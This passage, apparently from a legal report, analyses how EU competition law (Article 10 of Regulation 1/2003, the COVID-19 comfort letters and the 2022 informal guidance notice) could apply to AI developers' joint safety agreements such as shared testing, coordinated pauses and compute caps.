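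The decision would protect only the agreement that the Commission had examined. Other developers that copied its terms could cite it as a persuasive precedent but would have no decision of their own. The original parties could also lose their protection by changing the agreement. If they lowered the level of risk at which a model must be withheld, or if so many rivals joined that the market was no longer the one the Commission had studied, a court could treat the result as a different agreement. Article 9 lists the circumstances in which the Commission can reopen a commitment decision, such as a material change in the facts or misleading information from the parties. Article 10 has no such list, so the parties could not be sure when the Commission might reconsider.

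### Challenges in the EU courts

Unlike a letter with no legal effect, a formal decision can be annulled. Article 263 of the Treaty allows about two months to challenge a Commission decision. A member state can do so without showing any particular interest. A company or individual to whom the decision is not addressed must show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, individual concern has meant that the decision must affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. An ordinary customer affected by the late release of a model would almost certainly fail this test.

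A rival might pass this test. In *Metro* (1977), the electronics manufacturer SABA had refused to supply a German wholesaler, which complained to the Commission. The wholesaler then challenged the Commission's decision, which largely approved SABA's distribution system. The Court of Justice accepted that a complainant in this position could sue, but rejected the challenge. By analogy, a developer would have a good argument that it could sue if it had asked to join a safety agreement, been turned away and then objected during the Commission's consultation.

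Parties can win a favourable decision from the Commission and then lose it in court, as the European Broadcasting Union did twice. Under its Eurovision system, the union's members, mostly public broadcasters, jointly bought television rights to sports events. The Commission exempted the system in 1993. Commercial channels, including some that the union had refused to admit, challenged the exemption, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in 1996 because the Commission had not properly examined whether the membership rules were objective. The Commission granted a second exemption in 2000, but the court annulled that too in October 2002, finding that the Commission had clearly misjudged whether outsiders had enough access to the rights.

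An AI safety consortium could face the same kind of challenge. If it shared test results only with members, and admitted only companies that trained models above a certain size, smaller developers could argue that the size requirement had nothing to do with safety. The EU courts allow the Commission some latitude in complex economic assessments, but they would still expect it to explain why each restriction was indispensable. The Commission would also have no established method to rely on for valuing a lower chance of an accident.

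Annulment would revive much of the legal risk, since the decision would be treated as if it had never existed. The parties would be unlikely to be fined for the period in which they had relied on it, because they would have had the precise assurance from the competent authority that the Court of Justice required in *Schenker*. But a national court could again find their contract void, and customers could again seek damages.

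Even after the deadline for a direct challenge, a dispute could reach the EU courts through a national court. A national court that doubts whether a Commission decision is valid cannot set it aside, but it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and Article 16 expressly preserves this possibility. A company that clearly could have sued directly but missed the deadline generally cannot use this route. Most customers could use it, because they had no right to sue directly.

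### Why the Commission has not used its power

In September 2024, the Commission announced that every enforcement decision it had taken since May 2004 had either found an infringement or accepted commitments (reproduced by the Portuguese trade agency, Portugal Global, in *Evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*). A finding of inapplicability under Article 10 would fall into neither category.

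Workload, the most obvious explanation, explains why the Commission would adopt few favourable decisions better than why it has adopted none. A favourable decision takes officials away from cartel cases, and notification was abolished mainly to free them for those cases. But a prohibition requires at least as much procedure, including access to the file for firms that have strong reasons to contest each point. The Commission could have found the staff for one favourable decision in two decades if it had considered this important.

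The fear of reviving notification is a more convincing reason for the Commission to take no Article 10 decisions at all. One decision in favour of an AI safety agreement would encourage requests from the makers of batteries, medicines and computer chips, each claiming that its own agreement was just as new and important. The Commission could refuse them all, since no firm has a right to a decision, but it would still have to read the requests and explain why one industry had received special treatment.

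The risk of litigation must also worry officials. The Commission loses a fine and some prestige when it loses a prohibition case, but if a court annuls a favourable decision, it has also misled the firms that relied on it. The officials who first had to apply Article 10 had a recent example in the Eurovision judgment, which came only two months before the Council adopted Regulation 1/2003. The risk is greatest for agreements that raise novel questions, because they most need a decision and the Commission has little case law to support one.

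For a long time the Commission was evidently reluctant to reassure individual firms in any form. It used neither Article 10 nor its 2004 notice on informal guidance, so the convenience of guidance letters cannot explain the lack of Article 10 decisions in those years. The Commission has since begun issuing letters more readily. They are easier to write than decisions and no committee has to approve them, which has probably become a stronger reason not to use Article 10.

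The Commission also has other ways to achieve the consistency that recital 14 describes. National authorities must tell it about a planned prohibition at least 30 days in advance, and they may consult it on any case. If it disagrees with how a national authority is handling a case, it can open its own proceedings, which ends that authority's competence. It can also submit observations to national courts. These tools suit an enforcer because they let it deal with disagreements as they arise. They are of little use to developers that have not yet signed an agreement, because there is no case to take up.

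The best explanation for the lack of a decision is probably that the Commission fears encouraging more requests, a fear reinforced by the risk of losing in court. If so, a well-prepared file from a group of AI developers would not be enough to change its mind. The Commission would also need a reason to treat their agreement as exceptional that did not apply equally to other industries. Real disagreement between national authorities over AI safety agreements would be such a reason, and a much stronger one than the developers' own uncertainty.

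### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission has had an opportunity to reconsider Article 10 because it has been reviewing the whole regulation. It began an evaluation in March 2022 and commissioned a supporting study, for which researchers interviewed more than 250 outside lawyers and in-house counsel. It published its conclusions in September 2024. The Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules* (2025) explains that digitalisation had tested procedures designed for paper-based investigations, and that enforcement alongside the national authorities, though "overwhelmingly positive", could be improved.

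In a presentation to member states in November 2025, the European Commission listed the areas that its public consultation had covered:

- interim measures and commitments
- orders to preserve evidence, compulsory interviews and the inspection of business records
- access to confidential documents
- the rights of complainants and third parties
- cooperation between the Commission and national authorities

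Most of these would help the Commission investigate faster or would change how it handles a contested case. The list includes neither Article 10 nor informal guidance.

Firms also do not appear to have pressed hard for either. The consultation drew 82 submissions, including 29 from companies and business associations, 21 from national competition authorities and 17 from law firms or lawyers' associations. Some respondents raised subjects that the Commission had not asked about. The Commission's presentation mentions several of these, including legal professional privilege, remedies, investigation deadlines and fines, but not findings of inapplicability. Companies under investigation have an immediate interest in fines and deadlines, whereas companies that never signed an agreement because they were unsure of the law have no case to complain about. Their silence is therefore weak evidence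 that Article 10 is unnecessary.

Differences between national authorities have received more attention. Bonini (2026) reported in *Competition* in February that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, wanted to address the risk of fragmented enforcement and that the Commission would analyse its options until September. Preventing inconsistency is also one of the purposes of Article 10. But the consultation's discussion of fragmentation was mainly about stricter national laws on conduct by a single firm, which Article 3 of the regulation allows. Article 3 already prevents national competition law from being stricter than Article 101 on agreements between firms, so reform on this point would do little for a joint AI safety agreement. The national authorities also wanted to keep their stricter laws.

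The European Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but warned in its call for evidence, *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), that both the date and the content could change. In spring 2026, the law firm newsletter Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* still gave the third quarter as the expected date. By early December there was no public report of a proposal, so it is not yet known whether the Commission will propose any change to Article 10 or to informal guidance, though its consultation gives little reason to expect one.

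Even if the Commission published a proposal now, it would not help developers soon, because the Commission's timetable allowed about nine months for consulting the European Parliament and put adoption by the Council in 2027 or 2028. An amendment could give firms the right to apply for a finding, set a deadline for the answer or protect applicants from fines while they wait. Each of these changes would bring back part of the notification system, so the Commission would probably resist them. The Commission can already adopt its first finding of inapplicability under Article 10 without an amendment.

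## The unused 2004 notice and the COVID-19 comfort letters

In April 2004, just before Regulation 1/2003 took effect, the Commission adopted a notice under which firms could ask it for a guidance letter on a question that existing law did not answer. The Commission issued no letters under the notice in the eighteen years it was in force. In April 2020, however, the Commission took only two days to reassure the makers of intensive care medicines that they could work together. That reply is the most encouraging precedent for developers who want quick reassurance about a safety agreement, although it owed much to the pandemic.

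### What the 2004 notice required

A request had to meet three conditions. The agreement had to raise a question that case law, published guidance and the Commission's earlier practice had left open. A letter also had to be useful, which the Commission judged by how important the product was to consumers, how common such agreements were likely to become, and how large the investment was relative to the firms' size. Finally, the Commission had to be able to answer from the information the firms supplied, without further fact-finding.

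Meeting all three did not guarantee a reply. In its review of the first five years of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission (2009) recalled that it would give guidance only where this was compatible with its enforcement priorities. It would not answer hypothetical questions or consider an agreement already before a court or competition authority. Firms could ask about an agreement they had not yet carried out, but only once their plans were well advanced.

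The conditions on novelty and fact-finding were hard to satisfy together. If two AI developers had asked in 2018 whether they could test each other's unreleased models, their agreement would have been highly novel. But the answer would have depended on how closely the companies competed and how much the tests revealed about future products. To find out, officials would probably have had to question customers and rivals, which the notice ruled out.

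Asking for guidance was also risky because a request gave no immunity from fines, and the Commission could use the information in later proceedings even if the firm withdrew its request.

Few firms asked for a letter, and none had received one by the time the Commission replaced the notice in October 2022. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) called this record "nothing short of abysmal". In 2009, the Commission reported that none of the approaches "came close" to meeting the conditions, and suggested that firms really wanted the individual comfort letters of the old system. By 2022 it put more of the blame on its own rules. The European Commission's call for evidence that May, *Anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant market position*, explained that it had drawn the criteria narrowly so that notification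 would not return in practice. Its October announcement, *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust informal guidance notice* (2022), named the strict criteria as the reason nobody had received a letter. The Commission was promoting a replacement at the time, so it had some interest in criticising the old text. But the two explanations are compatible, since firms brought fairly ordinary questions, which did not qualify, and the conditions excluded almost everything else too.

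Officials did talk to firms in private. The legal scholar Giorgio Monti mentioned "quiet consultations" in Competition Policy International's *Business Cooperation in Times of Emergency*, though he knew of no letter the Commission had made public. A firm may learn from a private conversation whether the Commission is likely to object, but it gets nothing it can show a national court, and other firms learn nothing.

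The 2009 review contains some evidence that the lack of letters did harm. Some respondents told the Commission that legal uncertainty deterred investments. Others thought firms would restructure transactions, even if this made them less efficient, to bring them under merger control, where they could obtain a formal decision. But the Commission noted that those who wanted wider access to guidance letters had given no concrete examples, and that most firms seemed comfortable assessing their own agreements.

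The European Commission also argued that firms with truly uncertain cases had little to fear from fines, because its practice was to impose more than a symbolic fine only where guidelines, case law or earlier decisions had already established that the conduct was an infringement. This would make exposure 1, the Commission fine, fairly small for an agreement without precedent, even without a letter. But a practice is less dependable than the old immunity from fines, and it does not reduce the other exposures. It also might not help developers that agreed to pause training, because the Commission could treat the pause as an ordinary limit on output.

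### The Temporary Framework of 8 April 2020

The pandemic changed the Commission's approach within weeks. On 23 March 2020, the Commission and the national authorities issued a joint statement through the European Competition Network, where they coordinate their work. They said they would "not actively intervene against necessary and temporary measures" taken to avoid a shortage of supply, according to the lawyers Anderson and Apfel.

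On 8 April, the European Commission's *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020) explained in more detail what the Commission would accept. It covered cooperation on essential products and services that the outbreak had made scarce, notably medicines and medical equipment.

Some of this cooperation raised no concerns even under the ordinary rules, provided there were sufficient safeguards. Manufacturers could ask a trade association or an independent adviser to add up their production figures and predict demand in each country. The association or adviser could then ask each company separately whether it could fill a gap in supply, as long as no company saw a competitor's individual data.

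The framework's more important concession concerned companies that needed to decide together which factory would make which medicine, and to exchange commercially sensitive information in order to do so. The Commission acknowledged that this would normally be problematic. During the outbreak it would accept such coordination on three conditions:

- The companies designed the measures to increase output in the most efficient way, and the measures were objectively necessary to address or avoid a shortage.
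- The measures were temporary.
- They went no further than strictly necessary to deal with the shortage.

Companies also had to document their exchanges and agreements and show the records to the Commission on request. If a public authority encouraged or coordinated the work, this counted in the companies' favour. If an authority made an "imperative request" for temporary cooperation, the Commission considered the cooperation allowed.

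The Commission said that coordination meeting the criteria would either comply with competition law or, given the emergency, not be an enforcement priority, but it did not specify which. The difference hardly matters to a company worried only about the Commission, but it matters a great deal in a national court, because an agreement that the Commission has merely chosen not to pursue may still be unlawful.

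Firms that were still unsure could contact a dedicated mailbox. The Commission offered, "exceptionally and at its own discretion", to answer some requests with an ad hoc comfort letter, but it set no deadline for doing so. The European Union's note to the OECD, *The Role of Competition Policy in Promoting Economic Recovery* (2020), described the letters as an exception to self-assessment for "situations of extreme urgency".

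### The letter to Medicines for Europe

The Commission issued its first comfort letter on the day it adopted the framework. The letter went to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug manufacturers, which had sent its submission on 6 April. Olivier Guersent, the director-general of the Commission's competition department, signed it on 8 April (the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020)). The process involved somewhat more work than the two days suggest, since the association had also given explanations before and after its submission.

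COVID-19 patients on ventilators needed unusually large amounts of sedatives, muscle relaxants, strong painkillers and other medicines. Hospitals and distributors could not predict demand, so they might order too much as a precaution and worsen shortages elsewhere. The association wanted its members and other manufacturers to respond together.

The Commission allowed the manufacturers to model demand jointly and to identify spare capacity and existing stocks. They could agree which factories would switch to a different medicine, so that they did not all make the same few products while other medicines ran short. They could also supply one another with active ingredients and shift production, stocks and possibly distribution as needs changed. In normal times, competitors that divided up production like this would probably face a cartel investigation.

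The participants still could not discuss prices or coordinate on anything not strictly necessary to improve supply. They also had to agree not to raise prices unduly beyond any increase in their costs.

The association accepted four safeguards. First, any pharmaceutical manufacturer could join. Second, the participants would keep minutes of every meeting and send the Commission copies of any agreements they made. Third, they would exchange confidential information only where indispensable. The association or an outside company would collect the data and circulate only aggregated figures, and the Commission would provide a controlled forum for any necessary sensitive discussions. Fourth, the cooperation would last only until the risk of shortages had passed, including during a possible second wave, and the Commission could tell the association when it had.

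On these terms, Guersent wrote that "in the present exceptional circumstances" the cooperation did "not raise concerns under Article 101". He based this conclusion on the facts the association had supplied and added that the Commission had consulted the national competition authorities. He did not say whether the agreement fell outside Article 101(1) or met the conditions of Article 101(3).

Ünekbaş writes in the *Yearbook of Antitrust and Regulatory Studies* that such letters are not legally binding but could create reasonable expectations for their recipients. That fits the test in *Schenker*, since a signed statement about a described agreement looks very much like a precise assurance from the competent authority. Manufacturers that kept to the conditions therefore had good protection from a Commission fine. National authorities had been consulted and were unlikely to object, although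 they remained free to do so. National courts could still reach a different view, and the letter did not protect anyone outside the EU.

Few people would have sued a manufacturer for producing more sedatives during a pandemic. A letter approving a coordinated pause would be much more likely to be tested in court, because customers and excluded rivals would have a reason to sue.

The letter also covered manufacturers that joined the cooperation later, so they did not have to make their own requests. The Commission announced the letter on 8 April but did not publish it until 29 April, according to Morgan Lewis' *COVID-19 The Return of the Comfort Letter*, so other industries had to wait to learn the details.

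### The vaccine matchmaking letter

The next letter came nearly a year later, when the main concern was vaccine supply. A Commission task force was hosting an online event on 29 and 31 March 2021 to match vaccine producers with companies that had raw materials or spare capacity. The European Commission's *Daily News 29 / 03 / 2021* (2021) reported over 300 participating companies from 25 member states. The consultancies Ecorys and Sociedade Portuguesa de Inovação, which were organising the event for the Commission, asked whether it complied with Article 101. They were in contact with the competition department from 19 March, and Guersent signed the reply on 25 March (the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021)).

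The companies would meet privately online for 20 minutes at a time. Most operated at different levels of the supply chain, but some were direct competitors, such as vaccine developers. The Commission saw no concerns under Article 101 if all participants limited exchanges of confidential business information to what was indispensable for solving the supply problems. Direct competitors could not share confidential information about their competing products, including prices, costs, sales, investment plans and customer lists. If they thought such an exchange was indispensable, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand.

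Because not even the organisers could listen to the meetings, the Commission relied on records. Competitors had to note which topics they discussed, and the organisers had to record who met whom.

This letter gave much less protection than the one to Medicines for Europe. It covered conversations at the event but not any cooperation that followed, so a supplier and a vaccine maker that agreed to work together had to assess their agreement themselves. Competitors were covered only for exchanging non-confidential information at the event. A similar letter for AI developers would let them meet to discuss a common safety threshold, but they would have to assess for themselves whether they could lawfully adopt one.

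The Commission also used the letter as a precedent. It held another matchmaking event in July 2021, on COVID-19 treatments, with over 250 participants. It announced in *Daily News 12 / 07 / 2021* (2021) that the same principles would "continue to apply". This saved time, but the organisers had to rely on a letter written for a different event.

The Commission withdrew the framework on 3 October 2022 because the exceptional circumstances no longer existed. The activities covered by the two letters have also ended, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus*. The number of comfort letters may understate the framework's usefulness, since many companies could have found their answer in the published criteria or in an informal exchange with officials. But the Commission issued only two (Mayer Brown, 2022) in two and a half years, during an emergency that affected the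 whole economy.

### Why the Commission could answer in two days

Many member states had told the Commission that they already lacked medicines or soon would, and the European Medicines Agency had helped it identify the risk, so it did not have to investigate whether there was an emergency. Officials could compare the medicines hospitals needed with what manufacturers could supply.

The competition department also did not have to decide whether cooperation was in the public interest, because other parts of the Commission had already asked for it. On 2 April, the commissioners for health and the internal market had called on manufacturers to raise production and work together. Hausfeld's *The European Commission’s comfort letters* highlights that the Commission was also going to steer the project. The Commission likewise encouraged and supervised the matchmaking event, which it hosted.

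The scheme's effect on output made the legal analysis much easier. Competition authorities worry that rivals will cooperate to produce less and charge more, whereas these manufacturers wanted to produce more of what hospitals lacked. Their discussions could still have led to collusion on prices, but the Commission could limit that risk by banning talk of prices and requiring minutes. A mistake would also have done limited harm, since the cooperation was temporary and the Commission would attend the most sensitive discussions.

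These circumstances let officials skip much of the work a formal decision would have required. The letter contains no market shares and no estimate of the possible harm to competition. The law on exchanging production data was also fairly well developed. That may be why the Commission created a special procedure instead of using the 2004 notice, which would have required it to find that the request raised a question existing law did not answer.

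### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

AI developers can make a good case that some of their agreements are just as urgent. If a developer discovers that its model can break into software that hospitals use, and suspects that its rivals' models can too, it needs to warn those rivals within days. A year-long procedure would be useless for that warning, and of little use for a joint test of a model due for release in three months. The Commission designed its comfort letters for cases like these, where the deadline is short and the legal position is uncertain.

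However, the Commission could verify the shortage of medicines, and it cannot verify every AI risk in the same way. Officials can confirm a reproducible security flaw with outside experts, but experts disagree about how likely a future model is to escape its developers' control and when that might happen. Officials would have to judge the benefit of an agreement to reduce this danger largely from the arguments of the companies that wanted it. That makes a reply in two days very unlikely, even if the danger is serious.

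The public interest in preventing a serious AI accident could be at least as great as the interest in supplying hospitals, but it is harder to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, as Article 101(3) requires. In 2020, manufacturers coordinated production of medicines that patients needed, so the product's consumers benefited. If AI developers delay a model, the delay harms their customers, while much of the benefit may go to people who would never have bought the model.

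The largest obstacle for pauses and compute limits is the framework's output requirement. Measures had to increase output, and the Commission cited limiting production to the detriment of consumers as an example of conduct it would not tolerate. Developers could reply that the framework accepted lower production of some medicines to make more of others, and that a pause likewise gives up some production now for something more valuable. But in 2020 officials could check within weeks whether hospitals were receiving more medicines, whereas nobody could observe an accident that a pause had prevented.

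Agreements to share test methods or warnings do not have this problem, and they may speed up releases by sparing companies duplicate work. They resemble the data collection that the Commission accepted in 2020 under its ordinary rules.

The lack of an end date is another difficulty. Each pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be temporary, so the Commission could conceivably approve a single pause of 60 days. But the commitment to pause whenever a model fails a test would have no natural end, and the reasons for keeping it may grow stronger if models keep becoming more capable. Officials who tolerated an unusual arrangement during an outbreak may be much less willing to approve a permanent one.

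Developers could come closer to the pandemic precedent if a public authority asked them to cooperate. The obvious candidate is the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. It could request reports of dangerous capabilities, chair the meetings and decide what information each company received. The competition department would then have an independent account of the risk and Commission colleagues present at the meetings. It could still disagree with the AI Office, but it would find the cooperation much easier to approve than a private agreement between rivals. Developers cannot arrange this themselves, because the request has to come from the authority.

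The safeguards from 2020 are the easiest part to reuse, though two of them would need changes. Aggregated figures conceal little when only a few companies take part. If two developers report a combined total of 50,000 chips reserved for training, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. An outside body would do better to circulate a description of the danger without naming the model or its release date. Open membership is also harder to offer, because detailed instructions for triggering a dangerous capability could help an attacker, whereas any drug manufacturer could safely learn which medicines were running short. Developers would need to restrict access for security reasons and show that they were not using security to exclude smaller rivals.

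The comparison with COVID-19 would be closest after a serious AI incident. If criminals were using several companies' models to attack hospitals, authorities might ask the developers to block the relevant capability for 30 days while software makers repaired the flaw. The cooperation would still restrict what the companies sold, but the harm would be measurable and the restriction would be temporary, narrow in purpose and officially requested. Most safety agreements are meant to prevent such an incident, so developers need reassurance before these conditions exist.

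## The 2022 Notice: how a guidance letter is obtained and what it is worth

On 3 October 2022, the Commission withdrew its COVID-19 framework and replaced the 2004 notice with a new one. Under the 2022 Notice, a firm can ask the Commission for a written opinion on its own agreement.

In its call for evidence that May, the European Commission argued that it could answer more questions because firms had come to accept self-assessment. Its reviews of the rules on cooperation between competitors and on sustainability had also confirmed that individual guidance was desirable. It expected the new notice to be especially helpful to firms with "emerging ways of doing business" and firms facing a crisis. AI developers planning joint safety work fit the first description well.

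### Which requests the Commission considers

No firm has a right to a guidance letter, and the European Commission may turn down a request that meets every condition. In point 4 of the Notice, the Commission explains that it cannot bring back a system inconsistent with self-assessment. Firms can at least apply for a letter, which they cannot do for a decision under Article 10.

Point 6 allows guidance only where it fits the Commission's enforcement priorities. The Commission mentions its focus on the most serious infringements but does not list its priorities, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether officials will take up a request about AI safety. Ünekbaş (*The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, 2022) expects this discretion to discourage requests, since a firm has to prepare a detailed file without knowing whether anyone will assess it.

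Officials then do an initial check of the request, which must meet two conditions. Under point 7(a), it must raise a novel or unresolved question. The 2004 notice required that existing law offer "no clarification", whereas now it is enough that the law and published guidance are not sufficiently clear. This could help two developers that want to test each other's unreleased models. The Horizontal Guidelines already deal with exchanges about future products, so under the old wording an official could have replied that guidance existed. The developers can now accept that the guidelines apply but argue that they are unclear on how to treat a safety test.

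Earlier guidance letters count as existing guidance. If the Commission gave one pair of developers a letter on joint testing, it could refuse to give one to a second pair with a similar plan because it had already answered the question. The second pair could follow the published reasoning, but the Commission's promise not to impose fines covers only the firms that applied.

Point 7(b) requires an interest in giving guidance, meaning that a public answer would add value in terms of legal certainty. The Commission's draft had asked for "significant" added value. ETNO (2022), an association of European telecoms operators, called for a more permissive test during the consultation, and the Commission left the word out of the final text. To judge the added value, officials consider one or more of four factors:

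- the actual or potential economic importance of the goods or services, particularly for consumers
- the relevance of the agreement's objectives to the Commission's priorities or the interests of the EU
- the size of the investments linked to the agreement
- how widespread such agreements are or may become in the EU

The Commission added the factor on EU interests in 2022. According to Bird & Bird's *The Informal Guidance Notice* (2022), it also began to count potential as well as actual economic importance, which helps firms whose agreement concerns unreleased products. It no longer compares the investment with the size of the firms. This helps the largest developers, because a €200 million safety project is a large investment but a tiny share of their turnover.

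The reference to EU interests gives AI developers their best argument. The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so joint testing would serve an aim the EU has written into law. Ünekbaş considers this factor the only real novelty in the Notice. He sees a forerunner of it in a comfort letter the Commission sent to GAIA-X, a consortium of European technology firms working on data interoperability and cybersecurity.

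Under point 8, the Commission will normally not consider a question if the EU courts already have a case on an identical or similar issue. It will normally also refuse if the agreement itself is the subject of proceedings before the Commission, a national authority or a national court. A hostile rival could therefore block a letter by suing first. For example, if a developer shut out of a joint testing scheme sued its members in a German court, the members would probably be too late to ask for a letter.

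Point 9 keeps the 2004 rules against hypothetical questions and plans that are not sufficiently advanced. The question "May AI developers ever agree to pause?" would be too hypothetical. A draft contract that names the parties, the dangerous capabilities, the tests and the maximum length of a pause would have a much better chance. Firms therefore have to negotiate most of the agreement at their own expense before they can find out whether the Commission objects.

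The Commission also does not issue letters on agreements that the parties have stopped carrying out. For example, if developers responded to an incident by jointly blocking a capability for 30 days, and the Commission took longer than that to answer, they could no longer obtain a letter.

The Notice leaves national authorities free to give guidance under their own rules, particularly on practices largely confined to one member state. Mayer Brown's *European Commission issues revised informal guidance notice* (2022) gives some examples. In March 2022, the Dutch authority informally approved two plans, one to buy electricity jointly from a wind farm and one for grid operators to use the same carbon price when valuing investments. The German authority had reviewed an agreement between food retailers on wage standards in the banana supply chain. These cases show that authorities will consider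 agreements with a public benefit, but developers that sell the same model in every member state would need similar assurance from many authorities.

### From the first conversation to the published letter

Under point 13, firms can discuss a planned request with the Commission's competition department informally and in confidence. For AI developers, this is probably the most useful step in the procedure. They can find out whether officials consider the question novel and what evidence officials would need, and can change the agreement before submitting a formal request.

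Parties to an agreement can apply alone or together. The Notice's definition of an undertaking includes associations, so an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could apply too.

A request must identify all the firms involved, state the specific questions and provide "full and exhaustive information", with supporting documents. Applicants must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, no national court or authority is dealing with the agreement. They must also mark their business secrets.

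The 2022 Notice also requires applicants to submit a preliminary analysis explaining why the question is novel or unresolved, why a public answer would add value, and how they think Article 101 applies. ETNO wanted the Commission to drop the last requirement as a new burden. The Commission kept it but asks applicants only to meet it to the best of their abilities. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2022) lists these demands among the reasons to doubt that requests will multiply. For large developers, the extra work should be small, because self-assessment already requires them to analyse the agreement. Writing the analysis for an enforcer is more delicate, since an honest analysis has to identify the agreement's weakest points.

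The Commission in principle relies on the information in the request and does not process incomplete requests. As under the 2004 notice, it can also use public sources. Since 2022 it can, in exceptional cases, also question selected third parties, while protecting the applicants' confidential information. This eases the conflict between novelty and fact-finding in the 2004 notice. For a request about joint model testing, officials could ask a few business customers or independent safety researchers for their views. They will still not carry out a full market investigation for an informal letter.

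The Commission may share the file with national authorities and discuss it with them before it replies (point 15). This consultation may protect firms in practice, because an authority that has already commented on an agreement is less likely to attack it later. However, authorities in up to 27 member states may learn of the plan. Their officials must observe professional secrecy, but the Notice contains no promise that they will not open their own cases.

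The Notice sets no deadline, but under point 17 the Commission uses its "best efforts" to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do. ETNO had proposed 30 days for deciding whether to accept a request and another 60 for writing the letter, and warned that companies would not use the procedure without a timetable. ETNO also asked the Commission to give reasons whenever it refused. The final text only requires the Commission to inform applicants in writing that they will not receive a letter. A developer that is turned down may not learn whether officials disliked the agreement, thought the law was already clear or had no staff available.

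The lack of a timetable matters most for urgent safety work, such as a joint test shortly before a release. In announcing the Notice, the European Commission presented it as suitable for crises and other emergencies, and told companies to use it if the pandemic worsened again. However, the Notice has no faster procedure for urgent requests. Officials could still answer in two days, as they did for the medicine manufacturers in 2020, but the Notice does not require them to hurry.

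If the Commission issues a letter, point 20 requires it to summarise the facts and set out its main legal reasoning. This is an improvement on some letters sent under the old notification system. Ünekbaş recalls that the Commission sometimes told a firm only that its conduct was not an enforcement priority, in what lawyers called a "discomfort letter". A national court can weigh an argument about why an agreement does or does not restrict competition, but it can do little with a statement about enforcement priorities.

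The Commission may choose to answer only part of a question, add points that the applicants did not raise, make the letter depend on certain facts or set an expiry date. ETNO argued that a letter should last as long as the agreement unless the Commission justifies a shorter period. That is reasonable for telecoms networks, which companies plan over decades, but harder to defend for AI, where a testing method may be obsolete within a year. Officials may also be more willing to approve a safety agreement if their approval expires.

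The Commission publishes every letter on its website, after agreeing with the applicants on a version without business secrets. Other firms can then use the reasoning, and customers, excluded competitors and foreign lawyers can learn that the agreement exists and how it works. The Notice mentions protection only for business secrets, so developers that regard the details of a dangerous capability as a security risk would have to settle early what the public version could contain.

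### What firms risk by asking

As under the 2004 notice, applicants have no immunity from fines while they wait, and the Commission keeps their information even if they withdraw the request (point 18). It can use this information to start an investigation, and a request does not prevent the Commission from opening proceedings on the facts described (point 19).

Ünekbaş thinks firms will feel that they are effectively incriminating themselves, and notes that the EU courts have long confirmed that the Commission is free to open proceedings in this situation. Mayer Brown tells clients that the Commission could use their information later, but thinks officials are unlikely to pursue an agreement they had "cleared" unless important new facts emerge.

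Mayer Brown is probably right about firms that receive a favourable letter, but the danger is greater for firms that do not. Suppose three developers submit a draft agreement to cap the computing power they use for training. They explain that the cap may limit output, describe how they would police it and estimate their combined market share. Officials react coolly, and the developers withdraw. The Commission now has a detailed account of the plan, including the developers' own analysis of its legal problems. If their training budgets later stopped growing at about the same time, the Commission would already know which firms to investigate and what agreement to look for.

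The confidential talks before a request reduce this risk but do not remove it. Point 16 requires officials to protect what firms tell them from disclosure to outsiders, but it does not stop the Commission from using the information. Point 18 covers anything supplied "in the context of a request", which could well include the earlier talks. A careful lawyer would first describe the type of agreement in general terms and leave out commercial details until officials had shown some interest.

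Asking before signing can also reduce the risk, because developers may then have no infringement to reveal, unless they have already exchanged sensitive information during the negotiations. Developers that ask about an agreement already in force are describing current conduct for which the Commission could fine them. If the Commission reacted unfavourably, they would also find it difficult to claim later that they had been unaware of any effect on competition.

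Ünekbaş also points out that officials have no incentive to write a letter about a proposed agreement they believe restricts competition by object, because they can open proceedings instead. This makes the procedure least attractive for coordinated pauses and compute limits, whose parties most need reassurance. Developers that only want to share test methods have less to fear from asking, but officials may consider the existing guidelines clear enough without a letter.

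### What a letter protects against

A guidance letter is mainly an aid to self-assessment. Under point 23, applicants remain responsible for judging their own agreement, and the letter creates no rights or obligations for them or anyone else.

In point 25 of the Notice, the Commission makes a valuable promise that it will in principle not fine applicants for anything they did in good faith reliance on a guidance letter. The letter itself may create no rights, but the Court of Justice accepted in *Expedia* that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes a notice. A developer fined despite such reliance would therefore have a strong case in the EU courts. However, "in principle" leaves some room for exceptions, which the Commission does not fully define.

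The promise covers applicants, not everyone who signs the agreement. The letter to Medicines for Europe extended it to firms that joined later, but the 2022 Notice has no rule that does so. If two developers obtained a letter on joint testing and a third then joined them, the third could not assume it had the same protection. It is also unclear whether an application by an industry association makes each of its members an applicant. Developers would be wise to name every participant as an applicant and ask the Commission to state in the letter what happens when others join.

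Under point 26, a guidance letter becomes inoperative, without the Commission having to revoke it, if the information it is based on differs materially from the truth. This applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. If a request stated that developers would exchange only the results of safety tests, and their engineers went on to discuss training methods and release dates, the developers could lose their protection even if their managers knew nothing about it.

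According to a footnote, an applicant also cannot claim good faith once the facts behind the letter have materially changed. Ünekbaş considers the promise on fines "largely illusory" for this reason. He cites *Langnese-Iglo*, a case about ice cream supply contracts in Germany, as confirming that new competitors or a slight change in market shares can justify withdrawing a letter. An agreement could thus lose its protection because it helped its parties gain customers.

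This objection has some force in AI, where market shares and the leading developers can change within months. But Ünekbaş conflates two provisions. Under point 25, market developments are among the reasons the Commission may depart from a letter when it re-examines the agreement. Applicants lose their protection from fines only if the facts on which the letter relied change materially. If the letter depended on three developers having a combined share below 50%, and their share rose to 70%, they should stop relying on it. If market share played no part in the reasoning, the same increase should not expose them to a fine. The developers can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Commission to state in the letter which facts matter and how far they may change. On a natural reading, they also remain protected for their conduct before a material change.

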